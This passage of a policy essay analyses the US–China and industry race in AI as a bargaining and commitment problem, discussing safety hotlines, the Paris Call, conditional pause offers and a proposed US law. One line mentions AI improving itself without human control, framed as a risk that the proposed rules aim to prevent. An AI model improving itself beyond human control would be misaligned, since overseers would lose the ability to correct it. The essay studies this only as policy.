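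Those reasons are weaker for a country that fears a disarming strike. The Soviet Union built a system called the "dead hand" to automate part of the decision to retaliate, and Rendall and colleagues think automation might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind. The 2024 statement also did nothing to slow the development of AI itself.

Xi visited Washington in September 2026, and he and Trump agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House said they had also settled on the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Amodei calls the new channel a hotline for reporting incidents.

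A hotline would help with misunderstandings. If an accident in a Chinese laboratory caused an American training run to fail, for example, a quick explanation might stop the US government from treating it as sabotage. But a government that reports an accident may reveal what its AI can do and how poorly it controls that AI, so it has reason to keep quiet about the most alarming incidents, and the other side might never learn of them.

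A trade promise from the same visit is much easier to check. China agreed to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Customs officials can weigh coal, and the United States could respond to a shortfall before it did much harm.

Any deal to limit AI would also have to settle what happens to American controls on chip exports. Amodei wants Washington to seek coordination with Beijing while keeping the controls. In the racing model, the controls would affect only how the two sides divided a deal. If they raised the American chance of winning from 60 to 80 per cent in the first case, China would expect 0.03 from racing instead of 0.21. It should then accept a smaller share, but the bargaining range would still be 0.30 wide. China may reject that logic if it thinks that accepting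 the controls now would leave it permanently weaker.

On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signers promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

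The missing signatures matter because a trust game depends on what every serious competitor does. Google's absence from the Paris Call matters less than that of Chinese companies, because Google promised outside evaluation in the White House accord, while Chinese companies signed neither agreement. The Paris Call may also have been easy for companies to sign because testing and incident alerts do not limit what they sell. For the same reason, such measures are less likely than a pause to bring an antitrust lawsuit.

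Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). This was a request, so governments could ignore it without breaking a promise. The United States and China can each veto UN Security Council resolutions, so binding oversight of their AI projects would need their consent.

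### Which obstacle does the record point to?

The table compares the promises that companies and governments have made.

| Promise | Would it slow AI development? | How could outsiders detect a breach? | What would a breach cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Yes, at OpenAI, if a careful rival was close to AGI | They would need to know how close the rival was | Reputation |
| Anthropic's February 2026 policy | Only with a clear lead, or if all rivals were careful | Risk reports and outside reviews | Reputation and perhaps recruits |
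| White House accord | No specific limit | Outside evaluators, if they have enough access | Reputation and perhaps stricter laws |
| Biden and Xi's statement | No | Intelligence about secret launch procedures | Trust, and a greater risk of accidental war |
| US–China safety channel | No | An unreported incident would have to come to light | The other side's future reports |
| Paris Call | No | Difficult, since signers can dispute when testing is appropriate | Reputation |

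Only the promises that companies made individually could delay AI development, and the strongest of these have lapsed or become conditional. The joint promises required little sacrifice. A commitment problem would produce this pattern, because rivals who cannot enforce a deal can rely only on promises that nobody gains much by breaking. But rivals who wanted to keep racing while looking responsible would make similar promises.

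The companies' conditional offers to slow down are better evidence of a commitment problem. In an essay that Felstead quotes, the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, said it expected the company to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. Hassabis had said something similar in January. The companies risk nothing by making these offers while there is no way to check compliance, so the offers might be insincere. Anthropic had begun working with evaluators by November. Its decision to admit them is a stronger sign of sincerity, since they may discover and report things that embarrass the company, but being open about a fast project does not slow it down.

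Hidden information makes agreement harder, mostly because it makes promises hard to check. For example, Anthropic needs to know how careful its competitors are before its own promises take effect. There is less evidence that talks have failed because one side overestimated its strength and demanded too much. People disagree about how dangerous AI is, and Trump's hostility to regulation partly reflects this disagreement. More disclosure might not settle it, for the reasons given in the earlier discussion of shared evidence.

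Whether indivisibility would block a deal is largely untested, because the main parties have not yet negotiated over how to share the benefits of superintelligence. Altman has compared AGI to a "ring of power" and argued for sharing it widely so that nobody holds the ring. Trump, when he talks about winning, treats it as a prize for one country. Neither statement shows whether the two governments would reject a particular division.

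The most serious alternative explanation is that some parties, particularly the American government, prefer to race. The American government has not offered to slow down even if China does the same. Some companies also seem to want a faster race. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". They also doubt that China is racing. If they are right, the American government may be a bigger obstacle than mutual distrust.

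Even Amodei wants to slow the AI race rather than end it. In November, he called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because AI could do so much good and partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. But he still hopes for an extra year or two to make AI safer before it reaches critical levels of capability. A company that refuses to pause might therefore still accept some other deal.

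A law could help show whether companies are racing because of a commitment problem or because they prefer to race. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human control, and regulate the pace of the most advanced development. If Congress applied such rules to all American companies, they could slow down without having to trust one another or risk an antitrust suit. A company that had offered restraint only because it expected no deal would have reason to oppose the bill.

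Support for the bill would be harder to interpret, since a leading company might favor rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow. The bill also would not bind Chinese developers, so a company could sincerely want every American competitor to slow down and still oppose it.
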